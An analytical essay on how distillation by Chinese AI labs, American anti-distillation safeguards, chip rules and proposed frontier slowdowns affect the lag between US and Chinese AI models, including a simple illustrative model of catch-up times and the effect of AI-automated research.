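A delay between finishing a model and selling it matters because distillers start copying a model soon after it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had finished that model in January but not sold it until April, MiniMax would have had to wait three months to start copying it, while Anthropic's own researchers could have used it the whole time. The published lag would not include those three months because it is counted from public release.

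Delaying a model's release achieves little if another company sells a model that is just as good. The company that waits loses customers, and distillers still get their data from its competitor. A delay also can't hide a breakthrough once the company announces it. DeepSeek had R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning.

### Have Chinese releases slowed?

In July 2026, Sokhansanj urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before committing to new restrictions. Some evidence has emerged in the months since, though most of it comes from anonymous sources.

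Zhipu AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with them too. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* blames the Chinese companies' difficulties on both the American companies' crackdown and the new chip rule.

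The chip rule makes it hard to isolate the effect of the safeguards. It took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5, which was due that month, but it could push the release into 2027. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Zhipu AI now sells. A project that size can run late for ordinary engineering reasons, though people inside a company may prefer to blame the Americans.

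Moonshot's release dates don't yet show a slowdown. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace the next major model is not due until January 2027. A person who knows its operations expects the gap between models to grow to a year or more, but only if the company loses all the computing it rents abroad. Such a delay would mostly be an effect of the chip rule.

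Zhipu AI's next model suggests that a follower might respond with its own research. The company released GLM-5.4 in late November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu AI's research will have made up for some of what the company lost.

The restrictions have probably slowed at least two Chinese developers. It is too early to say by how much, because a follower can use data it collected earlier to finish a model already in training.

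### The water-skier

Fear of China is a common argument against slowing AI down. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that if the United States paused over safety, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race*. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

In October 2026 The Economist explained why Vance's fear might be exaggerated, in an article carried by Hindustan Times. It compared China to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models in the same way, the United States would lose much less of its lead by slowing down than Vance feared.

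The argument matters because the heads of leading laboratories have called for a slowdown. AI Under Heaven mentions calls by Anthropic and by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and says a slowdown to improve safeguards may be "no bad thing" while Chinese companies feel pressure to copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Among other measures, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

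China's dependence goes beyond training data. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had been looking for something important to do and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. Its founder bet on language models because of ChatGPT. The newsletter also reports that Chinese equivalents regularly arrive four to six months after a new American model or feature.

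If American companies stopped showing what was possible, their followers would have to choose more of their own experiments. But that would matter less now than it would have in 2022. DeepSeek already knows that large language models and reinforcement learning work, and it can keep improving both while American companies hold back.

Chinese laboratories do a good deal of their own research, so they could make some progress without a leader to copy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the example of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Alibaba has used it to halve the memory some models need, and Moonshot has built it into training. Savings like these free up chips for training better models.

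The Economist also thinks American companies may regret closing off their models. As long as Chinese companies can distil those models, they remain followers. If they can't, more of them may follow ByteDance in accepting slower progress while they learn to develop models on their own. Successfully blocking copiers could therefore weaken the case that the leader can safely slow down.

### How long could the leader stop?

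The table uses the earlier simple model of copying and research to show how these effects combine. It assumes that the leader stops completely after the lag has settled. As before, slow copying means that the leader has cut the speed of copying by 90 percent, and the values are illustrative.

| Follower's own research | Time to draw level with fast copying | Time to draw level with slow copying |
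|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| Half the leader's former rate | 4 months | 22 months |
| Nine-tenths of the leader's former rate | Less than 1 month | 5 months |

A follower that does no research of its own can advance only by copying the leader, so the leader could stop for as long as it liked without being overtaken. Making copying harder also gives the leader more time, because the follower then starts further back and closes the gap more slowly.

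But suppose The Economist is right that closing access pushes the follower into doing more research. If the follower's research rose from half the leader's rate to nine-tenths of it, the leader could stop for about five months instead of four, so closing access would have gained it almost nothing.

Amodei's proposed wait is shorter than most of these times. If the leader in the model stopped completely for 90 days, the lag of a follower with half the leader's research would fall from 2.7 months to about two weeks if copying is fast, and from 15 months to about 12 if it is slow. The lag would grow again once the leader resumed. The proposal should have a smaller effect than a complete stop because it delays only one use of a new AI model, but the wait would repeat with each much stronger model.

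A leader that only slows down is safer still, as long as its research stays faster than the follower's. At three-quarters of its old speed, it would stay ahead of a follower whose own research ran at half that old speed. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast China's own research runs, so nobody can say exactly how much slowing would be safe. Vance's argument assumes the rate is high, while the water-skier comparison assumes it is close to zero. The Chinese inventions of the past two years make a rate of zero implausible.

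A leader could also watch its followers and speed up again if they came close. That would work only if its lead were longer than the time it needed to notice the threat and train a new model.

### When AI does the research

Copying a product has usually taught the copier little about how to design the next one. A copied AI model that could do AI research would be an exception, because it could help design its successor. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation already gives a follower a better starting point for developing later models. AI Under Heaven goes further, arguing that if a Chinese laboratory distilled an American model that could keep making itself more intelligent (recursive self-improvement), China would never need to copy the United States again.

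Automating AI research would help a follower that mainly lacked skilled researchers. Chinese developers have many good researchers but few chips, and AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Epoch AI therefore expects the advantage to go to the companies with the most compute. They can run more copies of the best models, so their lead could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same.

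How much the gap would grow depends on how well extra compute turns into progress. Suppose a thief has an exact copy of the leader's research model and a tenth of its compute. If progress rises in proportion to compute, the thief's research will advance at a tenth of the leader's rate. If progress rises only with the square root of compute, it will advance at about a third of that rate. In either case, the thief would still need to copy to keep up. It could come close to independence only if extra compute made very little difference, or if it had a better idea of its own.

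A distilled copy would probably be worse at research than a stolen one, because research draws on many skills over a long task and distillation passes on only some of them. Chinese researchers quoted by The Economist say a self-improving model may also need sophisticated infrastructure, such as systems to start thousands of experiments and check the results. A company that relied on distillation would not have built that infrastructure.

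In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. This was an informed guess, not a measurement, and the leading models have improved considerably since, so the gains are probably larger now. Amodei also seems to take the effect seriously, since his proposal would delay the point when a much stronger model starts helping to build the next one.

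If AI does speed up research, the lag in months will become a poor measure of the distance between countries. In Epoch AI's example, a follower takes three months to train a model after learning a rival's method. If the leader worked three times as fast as it does now, it would make nine months of progress at today's pace in that time. The follower could then be much further behind in capability even if its lag in months hadn't grown. Faster training would reduce the problem but take more chips.

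Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that such a lead is unlikely to be decisive because AI has no finish line and competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds. It compares this to the Soviet Union ending America's nuclear monopoly after four years. But bomb designs changed slowly, while a laboratory with automated research would change what copiers have to reproduce faster than before. The comparison would fit better if AI research ran into diminishing returns, since the leader would then slow down and its followers would have time to catch up.

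Automation may also change what is worth copying. If a company uses its best research model only internally, distillers can't collect its outputs, but spies have a stronger reason to steal its weights.
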